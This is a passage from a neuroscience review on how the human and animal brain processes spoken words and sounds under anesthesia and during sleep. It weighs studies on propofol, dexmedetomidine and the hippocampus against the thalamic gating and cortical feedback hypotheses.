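### Unexpected words under dexmedetomidine and propofol

Kallionpää, Scheinin and colleagues (2018) recorded the EEG of 23 healthy volunteers given dexmedetomidine and 24 given propofol to follow the response to single words, in *Spoken words are processed during dexmedetomidine-induced unresponsiveness*. They raised the drug concentration in steps until each person stopped responding, and then to 1.5 times that level, at which they presumed the person had lost consciousness. They played the unresponsive volunteers sentences that ended in either an expected or an unexpected word.

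The term "N400" can refer here to either the negative wave that a word produces or the difference between the waves for unexpected and expected words. Only the difference shows that the brain has related a word to its sentence. Kallionpää and colleagues looked for both between 300 and 600 milliseconds after the final word.

Under both drugs, brain responses to expected and unexpected sentence endings did not detectably differ. The wave disappeared under propofol but persisted under dexmedetomidine, where even expected endings produced a large wave, similar to the one unexpected endings had produced when the volunteers were awake. After recovering, the volunteers did not recognize the sentences they had heard while unresponsive.

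Kallionpää and colleagues interpret the surviving wave as a sign that the brain still partly processed the words. On this reading, the brain retrieved something about each word but could no longer use the sentence to anticipate it, so every ending was unexpected. But dexmedetomidine produces an EEG much like that of N2 sleep, in which any sound can trigger a K-complex at about the same delay as an N400. Some of the "N400" under dexmedetomidine could be a similar reaction to sound, regardless of meaning. The result is good evidence that the brain responds differently to spoken words under the two drugs, but weaker evidence that the response under dexmedetomidine depends on meaning.

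### Responses in and beyond primary auditory cortex

Scans and scalp EEG cannot show whether individual neurons still respond. In *Anesthesia-induced loss of consciousness disrupts auditory responses beyond primary cortex*, Krom, Marmelshtein and colleagues (2020) studied eight people with epilepsy who were about to have electrodes removed from their brains. One person took part twice, making nine sessions. The anesthesiologist increased the propofol over 20 to 40 minutes while the patients listened to trains of 40 clicks per second and, in seven sessions, to a handful of words. They had to press a button when they heard a target word.

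Krom and colleagues compared wakefulness with, at most, the first eight minutes after a patient stopped responding. The average BIS was 92 during wakefulness and 67 after responses stopped. The second state is lighter than ordinary surgical anesthesia, and anesthesiologists would formally call it deep sedation. The researchers did not shake the patients or shout at them, because this can wake someone from a light state, so they don't know how easily the patients would have roused.

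Their main measure for the clicks was inter-trial phase coherence, which shows how consistently brain activity lines up with a repeated sound:

ITPC = |(1/N) × Σ e^(iφₖ)|

N is the number of trials, and φₖ is the phase of the brain's 40 Hz activity on trial k, or how far it has moved through its cycle. Each term in the sum is like an arrow of length 1 that points in the direction of the phase. If all the arrows point the same way, their average has length 1. The average of two arrows has length 0.71 if they are at right angles and 0 if they are opposite.

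Across 612 contacts throughout the cortex, median coherence fell from 0.40 to 0.17. The share of contacts with a reliable response fell from 66% to 22%, nearly all in the temporal lobe. In primary auditory cortex, however, fine wires still recorded a median coherence of 0.73, and neurons kept firing in response to words. Of 59 responses from 20 units (a unit is one neuron, or a few that the electrode cannot separate), 70% did not change significantly, 20% grew stronger and 10% grew weaker.

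Farther along the same fold of cortex, in an area where responses began at about 52 milliseconds instead of 17, coherence fell from 0.84 to 0.15. Of 55 responses to words there, 71% weakened and none strengthened. In two other higher auditory areas, responses to the clicks were weak but became slightly more coherent under propofol. The drop in coherence came from one patient and the increase from another, so the contrast may reflect differences between people as much as between areas.

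The choice of measure also affects the result. One cycle at 40 Hz lasts 25 milliseconds, so a delay of 12.5 milliseconds shifts the response by half a cycle. Random variation in the delay, with a standard deviation of 5 milliseconds, would lower the coherence of an otherwise perfect response from 1 to about 0.45. Such jitter cannot fully explain the observed drop in coherence, because the strength of the 40 Hz response to the clicks also fell. But Krom and colleagues found that the fast "gamma" activity (40 to 200 Hz) evoked by words at responsive temporal-lobe contacts increased, with its median peak rising from about 19% to about 42% above the background. Although researchers often use gamma activity as a stand-in for neural firing, the two diverged here.

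The patients heard at most seven different words, over and over. A neuron that responded to one of them could have been responding to its sound, so the experiment shows how far a word's signal traveled in cortex but provides little evidence about whether the brain processed its meaning.

In monkeys, researchers can record from several chosen brain areas at once. Neuroscience News describes work by Tauber and colleagues (2024), who played tones to two monkeys before and during propofol anesthesia and paired some of the tones with a puff of air to the face. When the monkeys were awake, the stimuli increased alpha and beta activity in every cortical area. Under propofol, this response was weaker in the auditory part of the temporal lobe and almost vanished in the higher areas. The researchers could also extract less information about the stimulus from the recordings. Most of the loss occurred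 in a single step between auditory and parietal cortex, rather than gradually along the route as they had expected.

However, an unresponsive person may still understand speech. *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* describes a healthy volunteer who gave no outward response under propofol but showed the brain activity of mental imagery when an investigator asked for it. Four other volunteers in the study did not show this activity. Following such a request takes comprehension, memory and deliberate effort. If one person in a small group can do this, the group's average response to speech may not describe anyone in it well.

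### Broken patterns under propofol and ketamine

The local-global test gives a clearer picture of what disappears as the dose rises. It separates an odd sound within a short sequence from a break in a rule that spans many sequences. In *Auditory Predictive Coding across Awareness States under Anesthesia*, Nourski, Steinschneider and colleagues (2018) ran the test with vowels in six neurosurgical patients with electrodes on the surface of the brain. They tested the patients awake, sedated with propofol but responsive, and unresponsive. The recordings covered core auditory cortex, surrounding auditory areas, related areas farther along, and prefrontal cortex.

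| State | Local effect | Global effect |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | all four regions | all four regions |
| Sedated but responsive | all except prefrontal cortex | strongly reduced everywhere |
| Unresponsive | auditory cortex only | absent |

The global effect nearly vanished while people could still respond. Nourski and colleagues therefore argue that its presence indicates wakefulness, but its absence does not indicate unconsciousness. The missing global response in N2 and REM sleep is likewise compatible with several levels of consciousness, since a lightly sedated person who answers questions can also lose most of this response. Nourski and colleagues suggest that the loss of the local effect outside auditory cortex is a better marker of unconsciousness, though six patients are too few to establish this.

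Experiments with macaques show that the effects of anesthesia on sound processing depend on the drug as well as the dose. Uhrig, Janssen and colleagues (2016), in *Cerebral responses to local and global auditory novelty under general anesthesia*, scanned the animals with functional MRI while they were awake, under increasing doses of propofol, and under ketamine. Both drugs preserved or even enlarged the cortex's basic response to sound. Under propofol, the local effect vanished and the global effect became progressively disorganized in the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate cortex. Under ketamine, the local effect moved elsewhere and the global effect disappeared.

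The loss of the local effect seems to contradict Nourski and colleagues, who still found it in the auditory cortex of unresponsive patients. The two studies differ in species, dose and method. Functional MRI could also miss a difference that lasts only a tenth of a second. A later electrode study in monkeys supports this explanation. MIT News' *How sensory prediction changes under anesthesia tells us how conscious cognition works* reports that a local oddball increased gamma activity in an auditory area of the temporal lobe even more under propofol than during wakefulness. In frontal areas, a decoder could no longer reliably detect either local or global oddballs. The increase in gamma activity fits what Krom and colleagues found with words.

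Together, the propofol experiments suggest that sounds still have strong effects in auditory cortex but that these effects no longer spread beyond it. *The perioperative sensory–cognitive interface*, a review, draws the same conclusion from a wider set of studies. However, a 2025 experiment appeared to show much more processing in the human hippocampus, which is far from auditory cortex.

### Words and tones in the anesthetized hippocampus

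The hippocampus, deep in the temporal lobe, is essential for forming new memories of events. In *Learning and language in the unconscious human hippocampus*, Katlowitz, Shah and colleagues (2025) recorded from it in five people during surgery for drug-resistant epilepsy. The surgeons, who were already planning to remove part of the hippocampus, first took out the outer part of the temporal lobe to reach it. They then paused for up to 30 minutes while the researchers inserted a Neuropixels probe, a thin silicon needle that records at 384 points at once. The researchers isolated 405 hippocampal units.

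Propofol was the main anesthetic, and the anesthesiologist kept the BIS between 45 and 60. The patients had received inhaled anesthetics only at the start, at least an hour before the recordings. None of them remembered anything from the operation. The preprint describes no test, such as the isolated forearm technique, of whether they could respond during the recordings.

Three patients heard a series of brief tones in which one pitch made up 80% of the tones and another made up 20%. For two of the patients, the rare and common pitches were swapped halfway through so that a preference for one pitch would not be mistaken for a response to rarity. About a quarter of the 150 recorded units responded differently to rare tones. On individual trials, a classifier could tell the two pitches apart with 60% to 76% accuracy, but rare from common tones with only 52% to 56%, where guessing would give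 50%. Over about ten minutes, the response to rare tones grew and the response to pitch shrank, which Katlowitz and colleagues interpreted as learning. They also trained a small artificial network only to tell two pitches apart, and its activity came to distinguish rare from common tones as well. They took this to mean that a local circuit could produce the effect on its own.

Two patients heard 10 to 20 minutes of spoken stories or an educational video, which yielded 3,024 words for one patient and 1,565 for the other. To test for meaning, the researchers used word embeddings, lists of 300 numbers that a computer derives from the way words occur together in large collections of text. Words with similar uses get similar lists, so "dog" is closer to "cat" than to "pen". After compressing the lists, the researchers fitted a linear model for each unit:

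predicted firing rate = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The x values are a word's compressed coordinates, and the b values are weights fitted to the data. The researchers fitted the weights on nine-tenths of the words, predicted the firing rates for the remaining tenth, and repeated this until every word had been tested. The correlation between predicted and actual rates averaged 0.46. Because a common word such as "and" would occur in both the training and the test set, the researchers repeated the analysis with each word included only once, so that each word's response had to be predicted from responses to other words. The table includes the result of this stricter test.

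| Word property | Result under propofol |
|---|---|
| How common the word is | correlated with firing in all 195 units (mean r = 0.55) |
| How surprising it is after the preceding words | correlated with firing in 187 of 195 units (mean r = 0.11) |
| Position in the embedding, each word used once | predicted firing in 159 of 189 units (mean r = 0.17) |
| Membership of one of 12 meaning categories | 60.5% average accuracy, with 50% expected by chance |
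| Part of speech | 56.5% average accuracy, with 50% expected by chance |

Nearly all units distinguished nouns from other words, but only about one in twenty distinguished verbs. The next word's embedding predicted firing during the current word almost as well as the previous word's embedding did. Katlowitz and colleagues concluded that the anesthetized hippocampus was predicting upcoming speech.

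### What the referees questioned

According to SciTechDaily, *Nature* published the study on May 6, 2026, under the title "Plasticity and language in the anaesthetized human hippocampus". The journal has since issued two corrections, the later of which is an *Author Correction* (2026) dated September 1. Peer review led to the new title. In one report in the *Peer Review File* (2026), a reviewer objected that "unconscious" covers states the researchers had not tested, such as sleep. In two other reports, reviewers doubted that the changing response to tones was learning.

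Their doubts about the tones are convincing. The experiment did not use the local-global test, so adaptation alone could explain a larger response to rare tones. One referee noted that listeners can grasp an 80–20 pattern almost at once, so there is no obvious reason for learning to continue steadily for ten minutes. A gradual change in the depth of anesthesia, or neurons moving in and out of the probe's range, could produce the same trend. Katlowitz and colleagues reply that adaptation usually works faster than this. The classifier's success with rare tones was also not significant in one of the two patients, who contributed only 23 units.

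For the language test, the researchers added two more anesthetized patients and a comparison group of ten patients who heard the same podcasts while awake. Both the new anesthetized patients and the awake group gave results similar to the original ones. This only partly answered the most serious complaint, that there was no waking comparison, because no patient provided data both awake and anesthetized, and the awake patients had a different kind of electrode.

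The referees ultimately accepted the paper, but several of their points still affect how strongly it supports its conclusions. One warned that natural speech might contain hidden patterns, such as longer silences after nouns than after verbs, that a decoder could use without any access to meaning. Another pointed out that the hippocampal units fired more for common words, while most earlier work found weaker responses to them. The same referee was troubled that upcoming words seemed easier to decode under anesthesia than during wakefulness, which would be strange if the decoder were measuring prediction.

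How the preprint calculates firing rates may explain part of this. It divides a unit's spike count by the word's duration, and its analyses of word frequency and embeddings leave out words during which the unit did not fire. Hippocampal units fired only 1.6 times per second on average, so most of the remaining words probably had a single spike. One spike counts as 10 per second during a 100-millisecond "the" but only 2 per second during a 500-millisecond "hospital". A neuron firing at random would therefore appear to fire faster during short words, which are usually common. An awake person's neurons would show the same bias if analyzed the same way, so a match between the two groups would not rule out this explanation.

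To check for effects of word duration, Katlowitz and colleagues repeated the frequency analysis within ranges such as 0 to 200 milliseconds, which are too wide to remove the problem. They also fitted a model with duration as a separate factor, a much better control, and word frequency still mattered. The duration artifact also would not explain why surprising words evoked more firing, since surprising words tend to be long. But the duration checks concern word frequency, and differences in length between, say, grammatical words and nouns could still explain some of the embeddings' success.

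The evidence for prediction is the weakest part. Katlowitz and colleagues argue that sound cannot explain why the next word's embedding predicts current firing, because the listener has not heard that word yet. But neighboring words are related. If the next word is a noun, the current one is often "the" or an adjective, so the next word's embedding would correlate with the firing even if neurons responded only to the current word. A convincing test would compare firing during the same current word before expected and unexpected continuations. The finding that each word's embedding predicts firing when no word repeats is more persuasive, though at r = 0.17 it explains only about 3% of the variation.

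### Can both findings be right?

If propofol stops sounds from having effects beyond auditory cortex, it is surprising that neurons in the hippocampus distinguish nouns from other words. Depth of anesthesia does not explain the conflict, because the patients with hippocampal recordings were more deeply anesthetized (BIS of 45 to 60) than the patients in Krom and colleagues' study (BIS of 67), and so should have had less processing beyond auditory cortex.

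The choice of brain region helps somewhat to explain why the results differ. Krom and colleagues recorded single neurons in auditory areas, and Tauber and colleagues recorded in temporal, parietal and frontal cortex, so neither study tested whether hippocampal neurons respond to words. One referee suggested that pattern recognition in the hippocampus and processing in the cortex's hierarchy of auditory areas may be partly independent, with the first surviving anesthesia and the second breaking down. But the hippocampus gets most of its information from the cortex, so anything it registers about a word must have passed through some cortical area first. In the patients with hippocampal recordings, surgeons had also just removed part of the temporal lobe on the same side.

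Differences in measurement probably explain more. Krom and colleagues looked for responses strong and regular enough to stand out when a few sounds are repeated many times. Katlowitz and colleagues looked for slight tendencies across thousands of words. If a neuron fires a few percent more often for nouns, its response to any one noun will look like noise, but the tendency can become statistically clear over 20 minutes of speech. A weak, irregular signal could likewise pass through higher auditory cortex without producing a coherent 40 Hz response. The increase in gamma activity in the temporal lobe also shows that words still affected the tissue there, regardless of how the neurons' firing changed.

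The brain may not be able to use information that a computer can decode from its activity. Researchers train a decoder by giving it the correct answers, and it can use any statistical link between neural activity and a word. Neurons at later stages of processing receive no correct answers and depend on connections formed mostly while the person was awake.

Gosselin, Bagur and Bathellier tested how much anesthesia changes the neural code for sound that these connections would have to use. In *Massive perturbation of sound representations by anesthesia in the auditory brainstem* (2024), they recorded from the cochlear nucleus, the brain's first relay for sound, and followed the same neurons in mice from wakefulness into anesthesia with isoflurane or a mixture of ketamine and medetomidine. Decoders trained and tested in the same state identified sounds about as well under anesthesia as in wakefulness.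 But a decoder trained in wakefulness failed under anesthesia, because many neurons' responses had changed in size or even direction. Information about the sounds therefore remained, but a listener adapted to the waking code could not have used it.

A similar test in the hippocampus would require recordings from the same neurons during wakefulness and under propofol. If a decoder trained on responses to speech during wakefulness still worked under propofol, the rest of the brain could in principle use the signal. That result would not show whether the signal changed activity elsewhere or influenced anything the patient later did.

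For now, the two sets of findings are compatible if the hippocampal signal is weak. Propofol seems to abolish most of the strong, well-timed responses outside auditory cortex while leaving weak activity that still differs between words. It is less certain that these differences reflect meaning, since word length, word order and pauses could produce some of them. They fall far short of comprehension, which is what "semantic processing" suggests to most readers.

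### Why these states cannot be pooled

As the table shows, the conditions of these studies differed too much to combine the results into one estimate of how the brain processes speech during unconsciousness.

| Study | Drug and depth | People | How researchers judged the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues | propofol, light and deep sedation | healthy volunteers | conversation and loud commands |
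| Kallionpää and colleagues | dexmedetomidine or propofol, at or above the dose that stopped responses | 47 healthy volunteers | loss of responses |
| Krom and colleagues | propofol, average BIS 67 | 8 patients | button press to a target word, or clinical observation |
| Nourski and colleagues | propofol, before and after loss of responsiveness | 6 patients | responsive or unresponsive |
| Katlowitz and colleagues | propofol, BIS 45 to 60 | 5 patients in the preprint | BIS monitor |

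Even with propofol alone, different responses disappear at different depths. The extra response to ambiguous sentences and most of the global effect disappear while people can still talk. The local effect outside auditory cortex lasts until people stop responding. An average over light and deep states would therefore not describe any of them accurately. A surgical dose also affects breathing, circulation and body temperature, which can change neural responses independently of consciousness. For this reason, Krom and colleagues stopped two of their comparisons before the BIS fell below 50.

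Results for one drug are a poor guide to another, because drugs can have different effects even when people look equally unresponsive. A large brain wave followed each sentence's final word under dexmedetomidine but not under propofol. In macaques, ketamine eliminated the global effect, while propofol only disorganized it.

Natural sleep differs from all of these drug-induced states. Despite the similar EEG, Kallionpää and colleagues found no difference between responses to expected and unexpected sentence endings under dexmedetomidine, while Daltrozzo and colleagues had found one in N2 sleep. Repeated sentences may have helped the sleepers, so the drug may not be the only reason. Wilf and colleagues point out that non-REM sleep weakened responses in auditory cortex and in Wernicke's region, a language area toward the back of the temporal lobe, whereas Davis and colleagues had not found such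 an effect under sedation. Sleepers also lost the preference for meaningful speech. In addition, a sleeping brain can wake itself when a sound seems important, which a steady drug infusion makes much harder. Technology Networks' *Unconscious brains can still process language* notes that the hippocampal study covers one type of anesthesia and one brain region, and that its results may not apply to sleep or coma.

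## Where the sleeping brain stops a sound: the thalamus, spindles and cortical feedback

Most sounds that reach a sleeping person's ears have no visible effect, so their influence must fade somewhere between the ear and behavior. Researchers now look for most of this loss within the cortex, where it has several possible causes. For decades the standard explanation was that the thalamus stops sounds on their way to the cortex, but recordings from inside the brain have made the simple form of that idea hard to believe.

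### How the thalamus could act as a gate

Relay cells in the thalamus pass signals from the senses to the cortex, and they can fire in two ways. In tonic firing, a cell produces single spikes at a rate that depends on its input. In burst firing, it produces a few spikes in rapid succession and then falls silent. *Urethane anesthesia depresses activities of thalamocortical neurons* cites early recordings in which relay cells fired more bursts and fewer single spikes during sleep. Researchers inferred that tonic firing relays sensory information and that bursts block it.

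The thalamic gating hypothesis explains the switch as a chain of events:

1. As a person falls asleep, the brain releases less acetylcholine, noradrenaline and other neuromodulators, the chemicals that keep relay cells excitable during wakefulness.
2. Potassium channels in the relay cells then open, and positive charge leaks out. The voltage inside each cell becomes more negative, which is called hyperpolarization, so the same input is less likely to trigger a spike.
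3. The negative voltage also resets a set of calcium channels, called T-type channels, that are inactive at waking voltages. The next excitation opens them, calcium flows in, and the cell fires a burst.
4. The reticular nucleus, a thin layer of inhibitory cells around the thalamus, hyperpolarizes the relay cells further. When this inhibition fades, they rebound with a burst, which excites the reticular nucleus again.
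5. The loop repeats 11 to 16 times a second and carries the cortex along with it, producing a sleep spindle.

*High-frequency oscillations and sleep spindles in epilepsy*, a recent review, gives the same account of the last three steps. These steps matter for gating because a burst reflects its input poorly. Tonic firing rises and falls with the signal, whereas a weak sound and a strong one may trigger much the same burst. After a burst, the calcium channels need roughly a tenth of a second at a negative voltage before they can open again. A bursting cell therefore can't keep up with a train of 40 clicks per second, in which a click arrives every 25 milliseconds. If most relay cells were limited to bursts during non-REM sleep, the cortex should register the start of the train but follow the individual clicks badly.

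Bursts don't prove that the gate is closed, though. *Neural Coding With Bursts* points out that they also occur during wakefulness, and describes an experiment in which bursts and single spikes carried similar information about what an animal saw. But the images changed no faster than about 16 times a second, so single spikes may still be better at conveying the rapid detail that is important in speech.

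The cortex also helps control the supposed gate. *Coordination of cortical and thalamic activity during non-REM sleep in humans* reports recordings from electrodes in both structures, in which cortical cells fell silent before thalamic cells did. The silence hyperpolarized the thalamic cells and triggered a spindle, which traveled back to a limited part of the cortex. So the cortex can set off a local spindle, and one part of the thalamus may be producing spindles while another is not.

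REM sleep is a problem for the hypothesis. Acetylcholine returns to high levels, spindles are absent and relay cells go back to mostly tonic firing, so the gate should be open. But people in REM sleep still respond poorly to sounds.

### Sleeping through noise

The best-known human evidence for spindle gating comes from Dang-Vu, McKinney and colleagues (2010), in *Spontaneous brain rhythms predict sleep stability in the face of noise*. They counted each person's spindles during a quiet night and played noises on a later night. People with more spindles tolerated more noise before it disrupted their sleep. The study followed 12 people over three nights, according to Scientific American's *Things That Go Bump in the Night*. The number of spindles per minute varies between people but is stable from night to night, so it could accompany some other trait that makes people sleep soundly.

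An experiment in mice provides more direct evidence of a cause. In 2012, Wimmer and colleagues studied mice with extra SK2 channels, which help cells in the reticular nucleus fire rhythmic bursts. The mice had longer-lasting spindle activity and less fragmented non-REM sleep, and it took louder noise to wake them. Their slow waves were about normal, so deeper sleep in the usual sense does not explain why they were harder to wake.

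Both studies measured whether sounds woke the sleeper, not whether they reached the cortex. To wake someone, a sound has to excite the systems in the brainstem and hypothalamus that end sleep, and it could evoke a full response in auditory cortex without exciting them. On many trials, sleepers' brains pick out their own names without the sleepers waking. Spindles might therefore let the sound through but protect sleep by making the arousal systems harder to trigger, or by keeping the cortex from reacting further. A closed thalamic gate would also raise the waking threshold, so the noise experiments are consistent with that hypothesis but can't distinguish it from these alternatives.

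Like spindles, the alpha rhythm predicts waking. In *Covert Waking Brain Activity Reveals Instantaneous Sleep Depth*, McKinney, Dang-Vu and colleagues (2011) played 13 people ten-second noises such as traffic or a ringing telephone. Each noise began at 40 decibels and was repeated 5 decibels louder every 30 seconds until the EEG showed an arousal. The strength of the alpha rhythm beforehand predicted how easily a noise would disturb someone. The prediction held for minutes at a time and across the usual stages of sleep.

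### Tones that arrive during a spindle

*Interplay between spontaneous and induced brain activity*, the EEG and functional MRI study that also examined K-complexes, provided a direct test by measuring the brain's response to brief tones that coincided with spindles. The team scanned 19 volunteers, 13 of whom slept steadily enough in N2 and N3 to provide usable data. Tones outside spindles activated the thalamus and primary auditory cortex, as they did in wakefulness. Tones during spindles produced no significant response in either region, only in a small area of the brainstem.

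This looks like a gate closing between the brainstem and the thalamus, but spindles take up little of the night, so each sleeper heard only about 30 tones during spindles and 534 outside them. The estimate for spindles was therefore roughly four times as noisy (√(534/30) ≈ 4.2), and a response as large as the one outside spindles could easily have gone undetected.

Comparing the responses to the two sets of tones directly is more informative than testing each for significance separately. In the right primary auditory cortex, the response was smaller during spindles (F(1, 12) = 4.48, reported as p < 0.05). That F value gives p ≈ 0.056 in the usual two-sided test. A one-sided test, which is defensible here because the researchers had predicted the direction, brings p below 0.05. The evidence is modest either way. The researchers conclude that spindles make transmission less consistent without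 abolishing it, and they leave open at which stage the change occurs.

Animal recordings have produced conflicting evidence about what spindles do. *Electrophysiological signatures of memory reactivation in humans* describes work by Halassa and colleagues in mice, in which spindles inhibited the relay cells that carry sensory signals but not cells in the anterior thalamus, which connects with the hippocampus and frontal cortex. This pattern would be expected if spindles blocked sensory signals so that the brain could work on memories undisturbed. But in 2016 Sela and colleagues recorded from the auditory cortex of sleeping rats and found that its neurons responded to sounds about as well during spindles as during the rest of non-REM sleep. The two results may both be right, because relay cells can fire less overall and still pass on a sound. The rat experiment tests more directly whether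 sounds reach the cortex.

In their experiments with competing voices, Legendre and colleagues also recovered both voices during spindles, which should have been harder if spindles blocked sound at the thalamus.

A sound's timing relative to slow waves also matters, mostly at later stages of processing. In the same 13 people from the tone experiment, the Liège team compared responses during deep sleep to about 150 tones per person played just before the trough of a slow wave and a similar number played just after it. The thalamus and primary auditory cortex responded regardless of the timing. A higher auditory area in the superior temporal gyrus responded more to tones after the trough, when cortical neurons are becoming active again. *Sound asleep* (2014), which used an algorithm to predict slow waves and time sounds to particular phases, also found that the brain's processing of a sound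 depended strongly on the phase.

### Auditory cortex in sleeping animals

In 2008 Issa and Wang recorded from single neurons in the primary auditory cortex of naturally sleeping marmosets, which are small monkeys. On average, the neurons responded to sounds about as strongly in sleep as in wakefulness, though some responded more and others less. The same was true in a secondary auditory area, and in both slow-wave and REM sleep. If the thalamus effectively blocked sounds during sleep, neurons in primary auditory cortex, the next station after it, should have responded much less.

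Nir and colleagues found similar results in rats in 2015. The average response in the core of auditory cortex differed by less than 8% between wakefulness, non-REM and REM sleep. The neurons also adapted to repeated tones about as much in each state, so they still responded more strongly to a rare tone. This kind of simple novelty response also survives in N2 sleep in the local-global test, and the rat recordings suggest that auditory cortex can produce it without input from higher areas.

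These results are strong evidence against a closed gate because the electrodes measured the cells' own firing, so K-complexes did not confound the measurement. But a rat sleeps in short bouts and has to notice predators, so its auditory cortex might stay responsive to sound during sleep in a way that a person's does not.

### Single neurons in sleeping people

In *Reduced neural feedback signaling despite robust neuron and gamma auditory responses*, Hayat, Marmelshtein and colleagues (2022) studied 13 people with epilepsy who had electrodes deep in the brain. Several of these researchers also recorded the loss of responses beyond primary auditory cortex under propofol. The patients heard clicks, tones, words, sentences and music from a bedside speaker during eight nights and six naps. They had no task, awake or asleep, so stopping a task could not explain a change in the brain's response.

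The researchers recorded neurons and local voltages with microwires, and the activity of larger patches of tissue with bigger contacts. They compared each response in sleep with the same response in wakefulness:

Gain = 100 × (sleep − wake) / (the larger of the two)

A response of 10 units in wakefulness and 8 in sleep gives a gain of −20%, and swapping the two values gives +20%. The table shows the average gains, with an asterisk marking those that were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

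| Response to sound | Non-REM sleep | REM sleep |
|---|---|---|
| Firing of neurons, all areas | −28% | −17% |
| Firing in primary auditory cortex | −15%* | no separate figure |
| Firing outside primary auditory cortex | −40% | no separate figure |
| Information carried by the firing | −17% | −12%* |
| High gamma (80–200 Hz), microwires | −8%* | −24% |
| High gamma, larger contacts | +27%* | +15% |
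| Drop in alpha and beta (10–30 Hz), microwires | −43% | −64% |
| Drop in alpha and beta, larger contacts | −82% | −67% |

The row on information needs some explanation. The researchers cut every sound into pieces of 50 milliseconds and counted a neuron's spikes during each piece. They then calculated the mutual information between the spike count *r* and the piece of sound *s*, which is how much knowing one reveals about the other:

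MI = Σ Σ p(r, s) × log₂ [ p(r, s) / (p(r) × p(s)) ]

Here p(r, s) is how often a given count and a given piece occur together, and p(r) and p(s) are how often each occurs overall. If a neuron always fired once for one of two equally common pieces and never for the other, its firing would carry one bit. If it responded wrongly to one piece in ten, it would carry 0.53 bits. A 17% drop from one bit corresponds to about one error in 40. Real neurons are much less reliable than this even before the drop, but the example shows how mild the loss was. The firing of some neurons outside primary auditory cortex still followed the details of a Mozart composition during non-REM sleep.

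At the microwires, the high-gamma response followed the loudness of the sounds as closely in non-REM sleep as in wakefulness (r = 0.58 in both), which helps to explain why EEG studies can track speech in sleepers. The larger contacts also followed the trains of 40 clicks per second, though this response fell by 26% in non-REM sleep and by less in REM sleep. It should have fallen much more if relay cells could fire only in bursts. Many bursting cells taking turns could partly make up for that limit, so the result does not show that every relay cell was in its waking mode, but the thalamus as a whole was evidently passing on rapid detail.

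The losses grew further along the auditory pathway. Firing fell by 40% outside primary auditory cortex, and the parts of a response after 200 milliseconds weakened more than the earlier parts. Across 25 microwires, sites that responded later also lost more in sleep (r = 0.73). The sample is small, but Hayat and colleagues cite rat recordings from many more electrodes that show the same pattern. Responses were also weaker in N3 than in N2, and weaker when slow waves or spindle activity were stronger. Spindles may therefore have some effect on how the sleeping human brain processes sounds, even if they do not block them.

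"Robust responses across the temporal lobe" fairly describes the sites that responded, but only 55 of 713 recorded units, from seven patients, responded to any sound in any state. The REM figures for neurons come from two patients. The margin of error for the change in high gamma at the microwires in non-REM sleep was also wide, from a loss of 24% to a gain of 8%. Gamma activity is an imperfect guide to firing here, as it was under propofol, because a microwire's loss of gamma in sleep was only weakly related to the loss of firing in the neurons beside it (r = 0.14).

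Scoring sleep was harder than in an ordinary sleep laboratory because half the sessions lacked the full set of sensors. In four sessions, the researchers relied on video and electrodes inside the brain. Their automatic scoring agreed with standard scoring 81% to 88% of the time, and the main results were similar in the patients with complete recordings.

Recordings from neurons are still the most direct evidence on whether a sound gets past the thalamus in a sleeping person, and they clearly show that it does. Wilf and colleagues' scans had suggested a greater loss between the thalamus and primary auditory cortex. The blood response they measured reflects several seconds of incoming signals and local processing as well as the first volley of spikes, so it could fall because the later activity falls.

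### The case for reduced feedback

Feedforward signals go from primary auditory cortex to higher areas, and feedback signals return and can change how lower areas respond. If someone expects to hear "envelope" at the end of a sentence, feedback could prepare auditory cortex for the sounds of that word.

The last two rows of the table bear on feedback. When an awake person hears a sound, neuronal firing and gamma activity increase, while the slower alpha and beta rhythms weaken. This weakening is called desynchronization because the rhythms depend on synchronized activity in many neurons. During sleep, the increases in firing and gamma activity mostly remained, but most of the weakening in alpha and beta disappeared. Hayat and colleagues interpret this as a loss of feedback with the feedforward signal intact.

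They inferred feedback from work on the same frequencies in other settings, rather than measuring it. In the visual cortex of monkeys, gamma activity travels from lower areas to higher ones and alpha activity travels the other way. Alpha and beta are also strongest in the deep layers of cortex, where many feedback connections begin. If the same holds in human auditory cortex, a change in alpha and beta is a sign of feedback. The patients' data do not test this inference, because the electrodes could not separate the layers of the cortex or track the direction of the signals.

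Interpreting the smaller drop in alpha and beta rhythms during sleep as a loss of feedback also requires assuming that the drop is a sign of active feedback. If the rhythms themselves carry feedback, a sound that weakens them might instead reduce feedback in wakefulness, and sleep would prevent that reduction. The assumption is plausible, because neurons that all follow a shared rhythm can convey little detail, and studies of speech and vision have linked the drop to feedback. But a smaller drop could also mean that the sound did not make the person more alert, with no particular change in signaling between areas. Hayat and colleagues consider neuromodulators a likely influence and leave open whether the feedback comes from frontal and parietal cortex, the thalamus, or circuits within auditory cortex.

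Another, more mundane explanation for non-REM sleep is that a burst of spindle activity could be hiding a normal drop in alpha and beta power. *Alpha Reactivity to Complex Sounds Differs during REM Sleep and Wakefulness* found that sounds increased power between 8 and 12 Hz in non-REM sleep, probably because they set off K-complexes, slow waves and the spindles that often follow. Spindle frequencies fall within the 10 to 30 Hz range that Hayat and colleagues measured.

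This explanation does not work for REM sleep, which has no spindles or K-complexes. The drop was still reduced by about two-thirds in REM, which is the best evidence that the loss is real. But the REM data come from three or four patients, and a rhythm that is already weak before the sound has less room to fall, so the finding is worth repeating in more people. The local-global test provides independent support, because the response that disappeared in N2 in Strauss and colleagues' study depended on prediction, and many theories hold that the purpose of feedback is prediction.

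A proper test would record from all layers of auditory cortex in a sleeping animal while switching the feedback connections on and off. If restoring feedback brought back the late responses to sound without waking the animal, the inference would be well supported.

### Slow waves and the spread of signals across the cortex

Another possibility is that signals reach the cortex but cannot spread through it. The silent phase of a slow wave lasts a few tenths of a second, and a signal that must pass through several areas stops at the first silent one. Researchers can test this by bypassing the ears and thalamus and stimulating the cortex directly with a magnetic pulse through the skull. During wakefulness, the pulse sets off a complex pattern of activity that moves between distant areas. *Consciousness in humans and non-human animals* cites studies in which these areas influenced one another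 less during non-REM sleep and the response to the pulse became simple and stereotyped.

In 2009 Esser, Hill and Tononi reproduced the effect in a large computer model of the thalamus and cortex. When they changed the simulated cells to imitate the low neuromodulator levels of slow-wave sleep, activity evoked in one cortical area spread less to the others. They called this a cortical gate. The simulation shows that these changes could be enough to produce the effect, but not that they do so in the brain.

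The account would explain why Andrillon's team found no preparation for a hand movement when a slow wave occurred near the word, and why sleepers lost the preference for meaningful speech in N3. It fits REM sleep less well, because the brain's response to a magnetic pulse becomes more complex again, much as in wakefulness, but the sleeper still doesn't react to their surroundings.

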